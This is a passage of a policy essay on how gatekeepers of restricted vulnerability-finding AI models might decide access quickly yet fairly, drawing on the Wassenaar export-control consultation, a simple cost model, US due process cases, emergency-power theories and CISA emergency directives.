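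Some lawyers still thought the rule did too little good to justify its burdens. Steptoe's *Cybersecurity Community Beware* (2021) argued that it burdened many people doing important security work in order to restrict a small amount of harmful activity. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) found that the exception depended so much on the facts of each case that it would help with few transactions.

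### What consultation caught, and what it cost

Commenters caught a serious mistake. As first proposed, the rule could have required a licence for the communications that get flaws fixed. BIS had said in its guidance that it did not know of most of the defensive tools at risk, and it learned of them from people who used them every day. The AI models that now find flaws and write exploits do the same work as the automatic exploit generators that Bratus described, so anyone drafting criteria for access to these models could easily repeat the mistake.

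A little over eight years passed between the 2013 agreement and the start of the US rule. The two comment periods account for only about three and a half months of that. Renegotiation took 21 months from Pritzker's letter, and almost four more years passed between the new agreement and the US rule. The official history in the *Federal Register* mentions no public consultation during that last period. Much of the delay came from consulting late, after 41 states had agreed on a text that none of them could change alone. Bratus and colleagues needed only ten months to publish their main objection, and spending a few weeks consulting people like them in 2013 might have saved years.

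It is hard to judge how much the delay harmed dissidents. The United States did not have these particular controls until 2022, although its encryption controls already covered many of the tools. The European Union had listed intrusion software since 2015, yet Hinck notes continuing revelations that European companies had sold surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators. Faster American controls might therefore have protected fewer people than their supporters hoped.

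This one case doesn't prove that consultation is generally worth the time. It is well known partly because the comments changed the rule, and few people write about consultations that changed nothing. The commenters predicted harm to research but could not measure it, since the rule never took effect in its first form. Many of them also had a commercial interest in a weaker rule. BIS might have found the same mistakes by issuing a rule and correcting it quickly. The rule covered a whole class of exporters and no attack was under way, so the case is more relevant to widening an access programme than to deciding a single urgent application.

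### A simple model of acting first or waiting

The simple model below compares reviewing a decision beforehand with reviewing it afterwards. It is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

Each day of waiting does harm *c*, because a defender goes unprotected or a suspected intruder keeps an account. A hasty decision is wrong with probability *p*. A wrong decision does harm *k* per day until somebody corrects it, plus harm *I* that no correction can undo. A review takes *R* days and always reaches the right answer, whether it comes before or after the decision.

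Waiting for the review costs *cR*. Acting first costs nothing if the decision turns out to be right. If it is wrong, it costs *kR* + *I*, so the expected cost of acting first is *p*(*kR* + *I*). Acting first is better when:

*p*(*kR* + *I*) < *cR*

If *c* = 1, *p* = 0.2, *k* = 3 and *R* = 7, the loss from waiting is 7. The loss from acting first is 0.2 × (21 + *I*), which equals 7 when *I* is 14. If *I* is 10, the loss from acting first is 6.2, so the gatekeeper should act first. If *I* is 15, that loss is 7.2, so the gatekeeper should wait.

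Rearranging the condition gives *R*(*c* − *pk*) > *pI*. If *pk* is at least as large as *c*, each day under a possibly wrong decision is at least as bad as a day of waiting, and acting first is never better. Otherwise, a longer review strengthens the case for acting first. With the numbers above and *I* = 10, acting first is better only if the review takes more than five days. A gatekeeper who can finish the review in three days should therefore wait for it, and spending money on faster reviewers reduces the number of cases in which anyone has to act before the review is finished.

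### Why withdrawing access is easier to reverse

The main difference between granting and withdrawing access is in *I*. If a company wrongly suspends a defender's account, it can restore the account as soon as it finds the mistake. The defender loses some days of use but keeps its earlier findings. Wrongly granting access has a larger *I*, because closing an attacker's account does not take back what the attacker has already learned. *I* is larger still when the decision was to tell somebody about a flaw.

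The table applies the model to five cases with *p* = 0.2 throughout. The other values are guesses, chosen to reflect these differences.

| Decision | *c* | *k* | *R* | *I* | Cost of acting first | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account on suspicion of misuse | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 4.6 | 7 | Act first |
| Give an applicant full use of a restricted model | 1 | 3 | 7 | 40 | 12.2 | 7 | Wait |
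| Admit the hospital maintainer, with no attack under way | 0.3 | 3 | 14 | 40 | 16.4 | 4.2 | Wait |
| Admit the same maintainer during an attack | 3 | 3 | 14 | 40 | 16.4 | 42 | Act first |
| Scan the maintainer's own code and send the results, with no attack under way | 0.2 | 0.2 | 14 | 5 | 1.6 | 2.8 | Act first |

The two rows for the hospital maintainer differ only in *c*. During an attack, each day of waiting does ten times as much harm, which is enough to reverse the answer even though admission is hard to undo. The scan protects patients less than full access would, so delaying it does less harm. But a wrong decision to scan exposes only one program's flaws, so the company can reasonably begin the scan while it checks the applicant.

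Suspension can do lasting harm. If the company cuts off a real defender during an attack and intruders steal patient records that night, restoring the account the next morning does not undo the theft. *I* may then be as large as it is for a wrong admission. Weak suspicion also changes the answer. With *p* = 0.6 instead of 0.2, the loss in the first row is 13.8 for suspending and 7 for waiting, so the company should investigate first.

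In the model, refusing an applicant during the review counts as waiting and adds a loss of *c* per day, even though the company can reverse the refusal at any time.

### Where the model fails

In the original example, acting first is better if *p* is below about 22.6 per cent when *I* = 10, or below 19.4 per cent when *I* = 15. No gatekeeper can tell a 19 per cent chance of error from a 23 per cent one, least of all for a new kind of applicant. The model is more useful when the two sides are far apart, as in the two rows for the hospital maintainer. When they are close, a gatekeeper would do better to look for ways to reduce *I*, such as limited access.

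The value of *p* can also depend on the policy. If attackers learn that a company admits people first and checks them later, more of them will apply, and an estimate based on last month's applicants will be too low.

The formula also assumes that the later review happens on time. Before a decision, the applicant and the gatekeeper both have a reason to finish the review, but once the decision is in force, the gatekeeper has less reason to hurry. Suppose a review before the decision would take seven days, but a wrong decision made without one stays uncorrected for 60 days because nobody reviews it. With *I* = 10, the expected loss from acting first is now 0.2 × (180 + 10) = 38, more than five times the loss from waiting.

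US agencies sometimes neglect such reviews. *Federal Rulemaking*, a GAO overview, notes that agencies often ask for comments on rules they have expedited but do not always respond to them. BIS did respond in 2022, and its corrections took effect 80 days after the interim rule did. A gatekeeper who relies on later review should set the review date in advance and have the decision lapse if the review has not happened by then.

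A review may be better or worse after a decision than before it. Afterwards, the company has records of what the account did, which are better evidence than an application letter. But people tend to defend decisions they have already made, so somebody else should probably do the reviewing. A public authority also needs legal permission to act before a hearing, and courts have their own tests for that. The model does not cover how long to keep a flaw secret, a related problem that researchers studying disclosure embargoes have modelled separately.

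Finally, the formula adds up losses that fall on different people. Suppose the company bears only a quarter of the loss from waiting, and the maintainer and its patients bear the rest. With *I* = 10, the company compares a loss of 6.2 from acting first with its own loss of 1.75 from waiting. It therefore waits, although the total loss would be smaller if it acted first (6.2 rather than 7).

Adding the harms together can also be unfair in the other direction. Admitting someone quickly may protect a million patients slightly but expose one small clinic to a ruinous attack, and a favourable total doesn't make that fair to the clinic. In the Wassenaar case, a bad rule would have harmed researchers and software companies, who wrote to BIS in large numbers. Delay harmed people under surveillance abroad, who were unlikely to write to the Commerce Department and depended on groups such as Privacy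 International to speak for them.

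## When may an authority act first and hear objections afterwards?

Public authorities in the United States may sometimes take a person's property first and hear objections afterwards. The Constitution's due process guarantee forbids government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without fair procedure, and courts have been deciding for more than a century how much of that procedure can wait until after the government acts. The main cases concern disability payments, frozen poultry, coal mines and banks, but the officials in them faced much the same problem as a gatekeeper who suspects that an intruder controls an account.

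### The three factors

The standard test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). In 1972 a state agency wrote to Eldridge, a disabled worker, that it thought his disability had ended. It gave its reasons and invited more evidence. He answered by letter, the agency kept to its view, and his payments stopped after July. He could have an oral hearing only later, and he sued to get one before the payments stopped. The Court decided against him after weighing three factors:

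- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would probably reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Eldridge's interest was real, but the government would repay him in full if he won. The Court also thought that disabled workers needed their payments less urgently than welfare recipients, who had won a right to a prior hearing in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). It reasoned that doctors' reports suit a written procedure and that hearings for everyone would be expensive. This reasoning is weakest on time, because a final decision came more than a year after the payments stopped, and the Court admitted that the hardship might be significant. Justice Brennan, dissenting, noted that Eldridge's family had lost its home to foreclosure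 and its furniture to repossession, and that parents and children were sleeping in one bed.

The two sides disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Reviewers had reversed 3.3 per cent of its decisions by one count and 58.6 per cent by another, which covered only cases that had reached a late stage of appeal. An access programme would also have trouble measuring its error rate. Refused applicants with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate among appeals overstates the error rate. The reversal rate among all decisions understates it, because every mistake that nobody appealed is counted as a correct decision.

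Eldridge had notice, reasons, access to his file and a chance to answer before he lost anything. The Court excused the government only from holding a trial-like hearing first. For an access decision that takes two weeks anyway, the case therefore supports exchanging letters beforehand, and gives much less support to cutting someone off without warning.

### Acting without any hearing beforehand

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the company got no hearing before the city acted. In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors ordered it to hand over 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten and wanted to destroy. The company refused and sued, arguing that there was no emergency, because the poultry would keep for three months in cold storage, and that destroying it would also destroy the evidence that it was sound.

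The Court sided with the city. It left legislatures largely free to decide when officials may destroy bad food without a hearing, and noted that someone would otherwise have to guard the barrels. The owner could sue for damages afterwards, though nothing fixed the date of the trial. The inspectors' finding would not bind the jury, and the inspectors would have to prove that the poultry was bad or pay for it. They had also shut down the company's whole business until it gave up the barrels. The Court thought this arbitrary and indefensible, but the company's lawyer had chosen not to press the point.

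The company had a good argument about the emergency. If food can safely wait three months and its destruction can't be undone, a hearing within a week seems worth holding. A sensible authority can do more than the constitutional minimum. The threat of damages was also a stronger safeguard in 1908 than it is today, because modern immunity rules protect officials from many such suits. A company that suspends an account has one advantage over the inspectors, because it still has records of the account's activity as evidence.

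Congress set a tighter timetable for coal mines in 1977, with disasters such as the 1972 Buffalo Creek flood in mind. A dam holding back mine waste collapsed in that flood and killed 124 people. Under the 1977 law, an inspector who finds an immediate danger to the public can order a mine to stop at once. The operator can ask for temporary relief, and the government must answer within five days. The order expires after 30 days unless officials hold a public hearing at or near the mine.

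A trial judge found this too vague and too slow. Reviewers had overturned three stop orders against one company, which had lost a good deal of money, and the judge wanted objections answered within 24 hours. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed on both points in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). It saw the three reversals as a sign that review worked, but added that a pattern of abuse might change the result. The reversals did not repay the company for the days its mine stood idle. An access programme ought to record how many of its suspensions reviewers overturn, because outsiders cannot show a pattern of abuse without such a count.

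The mining law's definition of imminent danger would suit access decisions with little change. Under that definition, a danger to the public is imminent if one can reasonably expect it to cause substantial physical harm before anyone can correct it. A gatekeeper could treat an application as urgent only if one can reasonably expect attackers to exploit the applicant's software before an ordinary check is finished.

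In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a longer wait, of up to 90 days. A grand jury indicted the president of an Iowa bank in December 1986 for making false statements to the FDIC, the agency that insures bank deposits. The FDIC suspended him in January without a hearing. The law required it to hold a hearing within 30 days of his request and decide within 60 days after that. He asked for an immediate hearing, was given a date 19 days away, and sued before that date.

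The Court unanimously found that even the full 90 days would be acceptable in many cases. It considered how much the delay harmed the banker, the government's reason for it, and the likelihood that the suspension was a mistake. The Court gave the indictment great weight because an independent body had already found probable cause to believe he had committed a crime. It also thought a rushed decision might hurt the banker, since an agency still in doubt would probably leave the suspension in place.

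Yet the Supreme Court had ruled against a much shorter suspension in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979). New York had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The law did not assure him a prompt hearing, so he was likely to serve the whole penalty before the state had to prove anything.

| Measure | What came before it | When the later hearing comes |
|---|---|---|
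| Stopping disability payments | Notice, reasons, a view of the file and a written reply | Decision more than a year after payments stop |
| Destroying food | An inspector's finding | No fixed time; the owner has to sue |
| Stopping a mine | An inspector's finding of immediate danger | Answer to a request for relief within 5 days; the order lapses after 30 days without a public hearing |
| Suspending a bank officer | An indictment by a grand jury | Hearing within 30 days of a request, decision within 60 more |

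A review is of little use to the person affected if it ends after the measure has done all its damage. If open-weight models catch up with a restricted model in 93 days, a defender who wins an appeal on day 90 gains almost nothing. An AI company also seldom has anything as solid as an indictment when it suspends an account, and may have only one automated alert. The mining law's five-day deadline is therefore a better guide than the banking law's 90-day deadline. A second analyst who checks the alert within hours could provide some of the independent scrutiny that the grand jury provided in the FDIC case.

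### Evidence that the government keeps secret

A government that blocks access on security grounds may not want to show its evidence. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, settled part of what the government must reveal. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, had bought four wind-farm companies in Oregon, close to a US Navy installation. According to Justia's case summary, *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014), the committee that reviews foreign purchases of US businesses first issued temporary orders that stopped construction and restricted Ralls's access to the sites. In September 2012, President Obama ordered Ralls to give up the companies.

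The appeals court ruled that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. The government could keep classified evidence secret, and the President did not have to disclose his thinking on sensitive questions. Squire Patton Boggs' *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) describes the ruling as the first in which an appeals court required such disclosure in a review of a foreign purchase. Ralls had been able to present its own case to the committee, but a company that has not seen the evidence against it can only guess what to rebut.

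Ralls gained little from its victory. vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation* reports that it received 3,487 pages of documents in November 2014, almost 26 months after the President's order. Mondaq's version of the article adds that Ralls still had to sell. The law firm Paul Hastings notes that the court reviewed only the procedure, not the President's judgement of the security risk.

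An authority that refuses the hospital maintainer on security grounds could follow the ruling without much delay. Officials can separate classified from unclassified evidence as they write their reasons, then send the unclassified part with the refusal. Separating the evidence at that stage is much easier than doing it two years later under a court order.

Emergency orders often end before a court can review them. The committee's temporary order lasted only 57 days, but the D.C. Circuit let Ralls challenge it after it had ended, because the committee might well do the same thing to Ralls again. As a rule of thumb, the court treats government action lasting less than two years as too short for courts to review fully in time. A defender that a government cut off for two weeks could therefore still bring a case afterwards if it could show a reasonable prospect of being cut off again.

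### Kaspersky and Binding Operational Directive 17-01

Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow-based maker of antivirus software, lost its US government customers without any court deciding whether the procedure was fair. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts the events in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018). By the summer of 2017, members of Congress and the heads of six intelligence agencies had publicly said they distrusted the company's products. On July 18 its chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, wrote to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) offering to help with any investigation. DHS thanked him on August 14 and promised to contact him again shortly.

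The company next heard from DHS on September 13, when the department issued Binding Operational Directive 17-01. Such directives are standing orders that set security duties and deadlines for federal civilian agencies. This one gave agencies 30 days to find the company's security products on their systems and 60 days to plan how to remove them. Agencies had to begin removing the products after 90 days.

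DHS wrote to Eugene Kaspersky the same day to invite a written response, and it published a notice inviting other affected businesses to respond. They had 45 days to do so, and DHS promised a decision by day 85. DHS gave the company an extra week and received a long response on November 10. It declined to meet the company's representatives earlier but met them on November 29. On December 6, day 84, Acting Secretary Elaine Duke confirmed the directive without changes. One of her officials answered the company's arguments in about 18 pages.

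The company argued that DHS had relied on anonymous and uncorroborated sources, that nobody had shown it had done anything wrong or posed more risk than similar companies, and that its chance to respond was inadequate. The dates lend some support to the last complaint, since DHS had known for eight weeks that the company wanted to talk but announced its finding before hearing from it. The 90 days delayed compulsory removal but not the damage to the company's reputation, and some agencies chose to remove the products early. Duke, who had made the original finding, also decided whether to change it.

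DHS did not accuse the company of wrongdoing and thought it did not need to. Antivirus software can read and alter almost anything on a computer, the company's servers were in Russia or within Russia's reach, and Russian law let the intelligence services demand the company's help. Duke found the unclassified evidence sufficient, though she had also seen classified evidence that supported it. She considered debarment, the usual way to exclude a contractor, but rejected it because it would have left the installed software in place. Before compulsory removal began, the company had also received a chance to respond, a meeting and detailed answers, far more than the owner of the Chicago poultry got.

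The company's best point is that DHS acted before hearing from it. Removal would not begin for three months, so DHS could probably have spared two weeks to hear the company's answer to a draft. The best defence of DHS is that agencies needed to start looking for the software at once, and a search across the whole government could hardly have stayed secret.

Congress then banned all Kaspersky products from federal systems, starting October 1, 2018, in a defence law that the President signed on December 12. The company sued over the directive on December 18 and later brought a separate suit against the ban. Judge Kollar-Kotelly dismissed both in May 2018. She found that the ban protected government computers and was not a punishment imposed by Congress, which the Constitution forbids.

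The suit against the directive failed for lack of standing, because a claimant has to show that winning would probably repair its injury. Cancelling the directive would not have done that, since the ban would still have kept the company out of the federal market and harmed its reputation. The company argued that it would at least regain the right to sell until October, but the judge called this right worthless because no agency would buy. Federal licences had in any case been worth less than $54,000, or about 0.03 per cent of the company's yearly US sales.

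The judge therefore did not decide the questions of fair procedure: whether DHS owed the company a hearing before the announcement, whether the company's later chance to respond was good enough, or whether Duke could fairly review her own finding. The appeal did not settle these questions either. Justia's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), a short summary, describes the appeals court as upholding the dismissal because the ban was protective and not punitive. Citing the case as approval of the directive's procedure would be a mistake.

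The same obstacle could defeat an applicant for access to a restricted AI model. Suppose a government removes the hospital maintainer from a list of approved customers, and the AI company then adopts the exclusion as its own policy. A court might decide that cancelling the government's decision would change nothing, and dismiss the case without considering whether the decision was fair.

### Whom due process protects

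Constitutional duties bind governments, not private companies, so none of these cases helps a maintainer whom an AI company denies access on its own initiative. The company can still commit in its contracts to giving reasons or a hearing. If it promises suspended customers an answer within five days, they can hold it to that promise.

The maintainer might have no claim even against a government. Due process protects what a person already has, and under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), hoping for a benefit is not enough. A new applicant is therefore in a weaker position than a customer who loses access, though a wrong refusal may do as much harm. Customers face another difficulty when a government orders the company to cut them off, as the US government did in June 2026. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing-home residents had no right to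 a hearing before the government stopped funding care at their home, because the decision affected them only indirectly.

These cases also do not help the victims of a wrong admission. Due process limits what a government may take from people, but it does not generally oblige the government to protect them from private attackers. A hospital harmed because officials approved a dangerous applicant would have to look for another legal claim.

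### Theories of emergency power

Legal scholars disagree about how far beyond the constitutional minimum a government should restrain itself in an emergency. Much of this debate followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, and concerned detention and surveillance, where mistakes deprive people of their freedom. The arguments need some adjustment before they apply to decisions about access to a software account.

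In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that judges and legislators should defer to the executive in an emergency, because officials have better information and can act quickly and in secret. Officials make mistakes, but judges who know less may block good measures as readily as bad ones. This argument fits a suspected intrusion well. If a gatekeeper sees an account writing exploits for hospital software, waiting for a judge would delay the response and probably not improve the decision much.

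The case for deference is weaker when a company has weeks to admit an applicant. An outsider can easily check whether the applicant really maintains a program. Gatekeepers also refuse too many people because they are blamed more for bad admissions than for wrongful refusals, and deferring to them does not change that. Posner and Vermeule could answer that a judge would face the same blame for ordering an admission that went wrong, so review might only replace one cautious decider with another. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they also argue that politics and public opinion restrain a president more effectively than law. This seems unlikely to hold for a secret list of approved customers, because voters cannot punish decisions they do not know about.

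In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman proposes letting the executive use emergency powers alone for a week or two. The powers then lapse unless a majority of the legislature renews them. Each renewal lasts about two months, and the majority required rises to 60 per cent, then 70, then 80. A fairly small minority can therefore eventually end the emergency powers.

An AI company could borrow this idea even though it has no legislature. One manager might suspend an account for three days, two reviewers might extend the suspension to 30, and anything longer might need a unanimous panel. People who want the restriction to continue would then have a reason to finish the review on time. A busy panel might forget to meet and let an intruder get the account back, but renewing a well-founded suspension should take only minutes.

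The objection that frightened people easily form large majorities is harder to answer. In the Kaspersky affair, Congress passed a ban broader than DHS's, with support from both parties, instead of restraining the department. Ackerman's requirement of rising majorities restrains the government mainly months later, when fear has faded, and by then many access decisions no longer matter.

Oren Gross worries that exceptions made for an emergency will stay in the law after it ends. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he therefore proposes that officials who see no alternative should break the law, admit it openly, and let the public decide afterwards whether to excuse them, for example through a pardon or a law that protects them from liability. A similar approach could apply to a disclosure embargo, although breaking one usually means breaking a promise rather than a law. Suppose an official has agreed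 to keep a flaw secret until Friday, but attackers start using it against hospitals on Wednesday. The official could warn the hospital maintainer, tell the other members of the embargo the same day, and accept their decision on whether to excuse the broken promise.

Gross's proposal depends on openness, but a public confession would alert more attackers to a flaw that has no fix. The official could confess to the group at once and to the public once the patch is out. More seriously, the people who judge the official may be the ones who benefited. Hospitals would forgive a warning that saved them, even if it leaked and ruined a small firm elsewhere. Gross can reply that officials never know in advance whether anyone will forgive them, so they will break a rule only when they are convinced they must. Chicago's food inspectors ran a similar risk, since they had to pay if a jury found the poultry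 sound, but they were acting under an ordinance that required them to seize bad food.

David Dyzenhaus thinks that emergency action can and should stay within the law. *The Constitution of Law* (2006) warns against "black holes", where no law restrains officials, and "grey holes", where a procedure exists but is too weak to restrain them. Dyzenhaus considers grey holes worse because they make unchecked power look lawful. He wants governments to design institutions that can review urgent and secret decisions properly. One attempt is Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission, which hears cases that rest on secret evidence. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, reads that evidence and argues for the person concerned, but generally may not discuss the case with that person after reading it.

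Neither Ralls nor Kaspersky had anyone on its side who had read the classified file. An access programme could keep a few cleared reviewers on call to read the intelligence behind a refusal within a day or two. Special advocates have complained, however, that they cannot test evidence properly without the client's help. Vermeule has objected that grey holes (legal limits too weak to restrain officials) are unavoidable, because judges in an emergency apply flexible standards such as reasonableness so gently that officials nearly always win. The best reply for Dyzenhaus is that a legislature can choose less flexible standards. Even a deferential reviewer can easily tell whether the government answered within five days or whether an order has expired.

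Elaine Scarry's *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) argues that emergencies need not rule out deliberation, because people can do much of it beforehand and practise what they have decided. Someone trained in CPR, for example, can act at once when a person's heart stops because others have already worked out the steps. Scarry's other examples include Swiss fallout shelters and agreements between Canadian communities to help one another in a disaster.

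This approach suits access decisions particularly well, because much of the checking does not depend on the attack. The AI company can spend two weeks beforehand confirming who maintains the hospital program and how well the account is protected, then open access within an hour when an attack begins. The drawback is that a list drawn up in advance favours organisations that somebody has already thought of, and Glasswing's early partners seemed to include no hospitals. But people learn CPR without knowing who will collapse, and a gatekeeper can likewise settle in advance who may decide at night, what evidence an unknown maintainer has to send, how much access that evidence justifies, and when somebody else will review the decision.

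## How do CISA emergency directives combine speed with procedure?

CISA can order federal agencies to act within hours, under a procedure that officials have to work out before any emergency. Congress created this power in December 2015. Section 3553(h) of Title 44 of the U.S. Code gives it to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and another law passes it on to the director of CISA. An emergency directive can require a federal civilian agency to take any lawful action that protects its computer systems, including those a contractor runs for it. The power does not cover national security systems or the systems of the military and intelligence agencies.

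### The steps in the statute

CISA may issue a directive when it knows of, or reasonably suspects, a threat, vulnerability or incident that poses a substantial threat to an agency's information security. It can therefore act on limited evidence if the potential harm is substantial, which makes sense when delay could be damaging. Unlike the coal-mining law, the statute doesn't require the danger to be imminent, so CISA can act on a serious flaw that nobody has exploited yet.

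The statute spreads its other requirements over time.

| When | What officials must do |
|---|---|
| Before any emergency | Write procedures that set thresholds and other criteria, protect privacy and civil liberties, and provide for notice to third parties who may be affected |
| While drafting a directive | Choose the least intrusive means possible in the circumstances and the shortest practicable period |
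| In the directive | State the reasons for the action and how long the directive lasts |
| On issuing it | Immediately notify the head of each affected agency and the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office |
| By February 1 each year | Report to committees of Congress on the specific actions taken |

Officials do the slowest work, shown in the first row, once, before any emergency, together with OMB and, where appropriate, federal contractors. The steps left for an emergency take little time. An official who knows why an order is necessary can write the reasons down in an hour. The only consultation that might delay a directive is with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's security standards, and it is compulsory only if the directive implements those standards.

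The statute sets stricter rules for using the government's own intrusion-detection and prevention tools on an agency's systems, which is more intrusive than issuing a directive. The Secretary can do this if a threat is imminent and a directive would probably be too slow. The Secretary must make the decision personally, judge that the threat outweighs the likely side effects, and tell the agency beforehand. Congress must be told within seven days, whereas an ordinary directive issued in late February need not appear in a report to Congress until the following February.

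The section provides no hearing or appeal, before or after a directive, and no independent reviewer. An agency that thinks an order is mistaken can complain to the White House, because the Secretary acts under the President's direction and in coordination with OMB. A vendor whose product the order covers has no such option. It may count as an affected third party and receive notice, but the statute sets no deadline for the notice and gives the vendor no right to respond.

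In December 2019, Congress clarified the vendor's position under binding operational directives, the standing kind that DHS used against Kaspersky. It added a clause stating that nothing in the section requires notice to a private company before such a directive is issued.

The lack of a hearing does little harm when agencies only have to install the vendor's own patch, because the vendor wants that too. It matters more when CISA orders agencies to stop using the product.

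### Two days to patch Cisco's software

Emergency Directive 26-03 is an example of the less troublesome kind. It concerned Cisco's SD-WAN software, which links an organisation's offices and manages the traffic between them. Expert Insights' *CISA Orders Emergency Patching of Actively Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Zero-Day* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker take control of a system remotely without logging in. Attackers had been using the flaw since 2023. Cisco disclosed it on February 25, 2026, and CISA issued the directive the same day.

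According to MeriTalk's *CISA Calls on Agencies to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems* (2026), agencies had to send CISA a first inventory of affected systems by 11:59 p.m. on Thursday and patch two vulnerabilities by 5 p.m. on Friday. Many agencies also depend on cloud companies. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, told these companies of their duties in an email to every provider on its list, *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026), published at 5:55 p.m. Eastern time on Wednesday. The providers had about 47 hours to find the software, patch it and report back, and those that had none of it still had to report.

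FedRAMP said it was collecting the answers centrally so that agencies and providers would not have to repeat the same questions and answers. It gave two addresses for questions but no way to contest the deadline, which it said CISA had set. This was probably acceptable for most companies, since the main burden on them was two days of hard work.

CISA had clearly been preparing before Wednesday. Along with the directive, it released a guide to finding intruders in Cisco's systems, written with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. Six agencies could hardly have written and approved it in an afternoon, so they had presumably been consulting one another while the flaw was still secret. The 47 hours were the time others had to carry out the decision and don't include the time CISA took to make it.

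A two-day deadline also could not undo more than two years of attacks, because installing a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside. Agencies therefore had to collect logs and other evidence as well. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive Over Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Flaws*, Bobby Kuzma of the security firm ProCircular took this as a sign that investigators were still trying to establish how far the attackers had got.

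Two weeks later, in a March 11 bulletin, CISA (2026) announced further required actions and told agencies to report on the logs they were sending to its central store. In May, The Record's *CISA orders all federal agencies to patch Cisco SD-WAN bug* reported another critical flaw in the same software. Cisco released the patch on a Thursday, and agencies had until Sunday to install it. CISA also told them to keep following the February guidance.

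CISA issued the urgent instructions first and the rest later, which let it act before it understood the whole attack. But this method can also extend emergency powers to decisions that are no longer urgent. CISA had two weeks before it added the March duties, enough time to ask a few agencies whether the new reporting would work.

The episode also shows that a fast procedure needs people available to run it. DHS had been shut down since February 14 because of a funding dispute, and CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, said that its cybersecurity experts were working without pay. An AI company that promises to review suspensions within a day would need to plan for having reviewers available on weekends and holidays.

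### Orders to disconnect

On Sunday, December 13, 2020, CISA's *ED 21-01* ordered federal civilian agencies to immediately disconnect or power down a range of versions of SolarWinds Orion, a network monitoring program, and to confirm by noon on Monday that they had done so. Attackers whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service had hidden a backdoor in the program.

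The order met most of the statutory requirements in a few lines. CISA gave three reasons: attackers were exploiting a widely used product, they had a high chance of getting into agency systems, and the consequences would be grave. CISA ruled out less intrusive means in one sentence, stating that disconnection was the only known way to reduce the danger. Agencies with the necessary skills also had to copy the systems' memory before switching them off. This preserved the evidence, which Chicago's inspectors had not proposed to do with the poultry.

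CISA's first order was too broad, but it was reasonable because nobody could have known on Sunday which versions were clean. Five days later, CISA listed five versions that contained the backdoor and cleared all the others, including some it had told agencies to disconnect. Any agency running one of those had lost a monitoring tool unnecessarily, though only for a few days if it could restore the tool promptly.

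By January 6, 2021, CISA had set detailed conditions for using Orion again. The NSA had examined a newer version and confirmed that it was free of the malicious code, but the restrictions on each agency depended on what investigators had found in its own network. An agency that had run an infected version could rebuild its system if a forensic investigation found no sign that the attackers had gone further and the agency first reported the findings to CISA. Agencies with evidence of a deeper intrusion had to stay disconnected until they had consulted CISA.

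SolarWinds had no formal part in CISA's decisions. A hearing before the initial order would have delayed an obviously necessary step, but the case for excluding the company was weaker by January, when a hearing need not have delayed anything. CISA was then warning agencies that even the repaired version of the software might be risky, because the attackers had probably studied the company's code and development methods. SolarWinds had a large commercial interest in that warning and knew more than anyone about those methods. CISA probably talked to the company, but the statute gave SolarWinds no right to see the evidence or to get an answer to its objections.

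CISA handled the restoration of service better in 2024. On January 31, its *Supplemental Direction V1* gave agencies until the end of February 2 to disconnect remote-access products made by Ivanti, after attackers had found ways around earlier fixes. The same document listed the steps for restoring service: reset and rebuild the device, upgrade its software, and replace every password and key that might have leaked. An agency that worked quickly could reconnect without waiting for further instructions. CISA also promised a progress report to the Secretary, the director of OMB and two other senior officials by June 1. An AI company could follow this example by stating in a suspension notice what the customer has to show to get its account back.

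### Ten directives closed together

The requirement to keep directives in force for as short a time as practicable has worked less well. In January 2026 CISA closed ten emergency directives, the most it had ever closed at once. HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives* (2026) lists them. Seven concerned vulnerabilities that CISA had since added to the KEV catalogue, so a standing directive, BOD 22-01, already required agencies to fix them. CISA judged that the other three, including the SolarWinds directive, had achieved their aims or become obsolete.

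The SolarWinds directive had been in force for just over five years, and the oldest of the ten dated from 2019. Six of the seven that overlapped with the KEV catalogue were from 2020 and 2021, and the catalogue had existed since 2021. Unless CISA was very slow to list the flaws they covered, those six directives had been redundant for years.

The directives lasted this long because they had no end date. The SolarWinds order was to last until every agency had installed the coming patch or CISA ended it some other way. The Ivanti order was to last until CISA determined that every agency had done everything the order required. Such clauses arguably satisfy the duty to state a duration, but they tie the end of the emergency to the slowest agency and depend on someone at CISA remembering to check whether agencies have complied.

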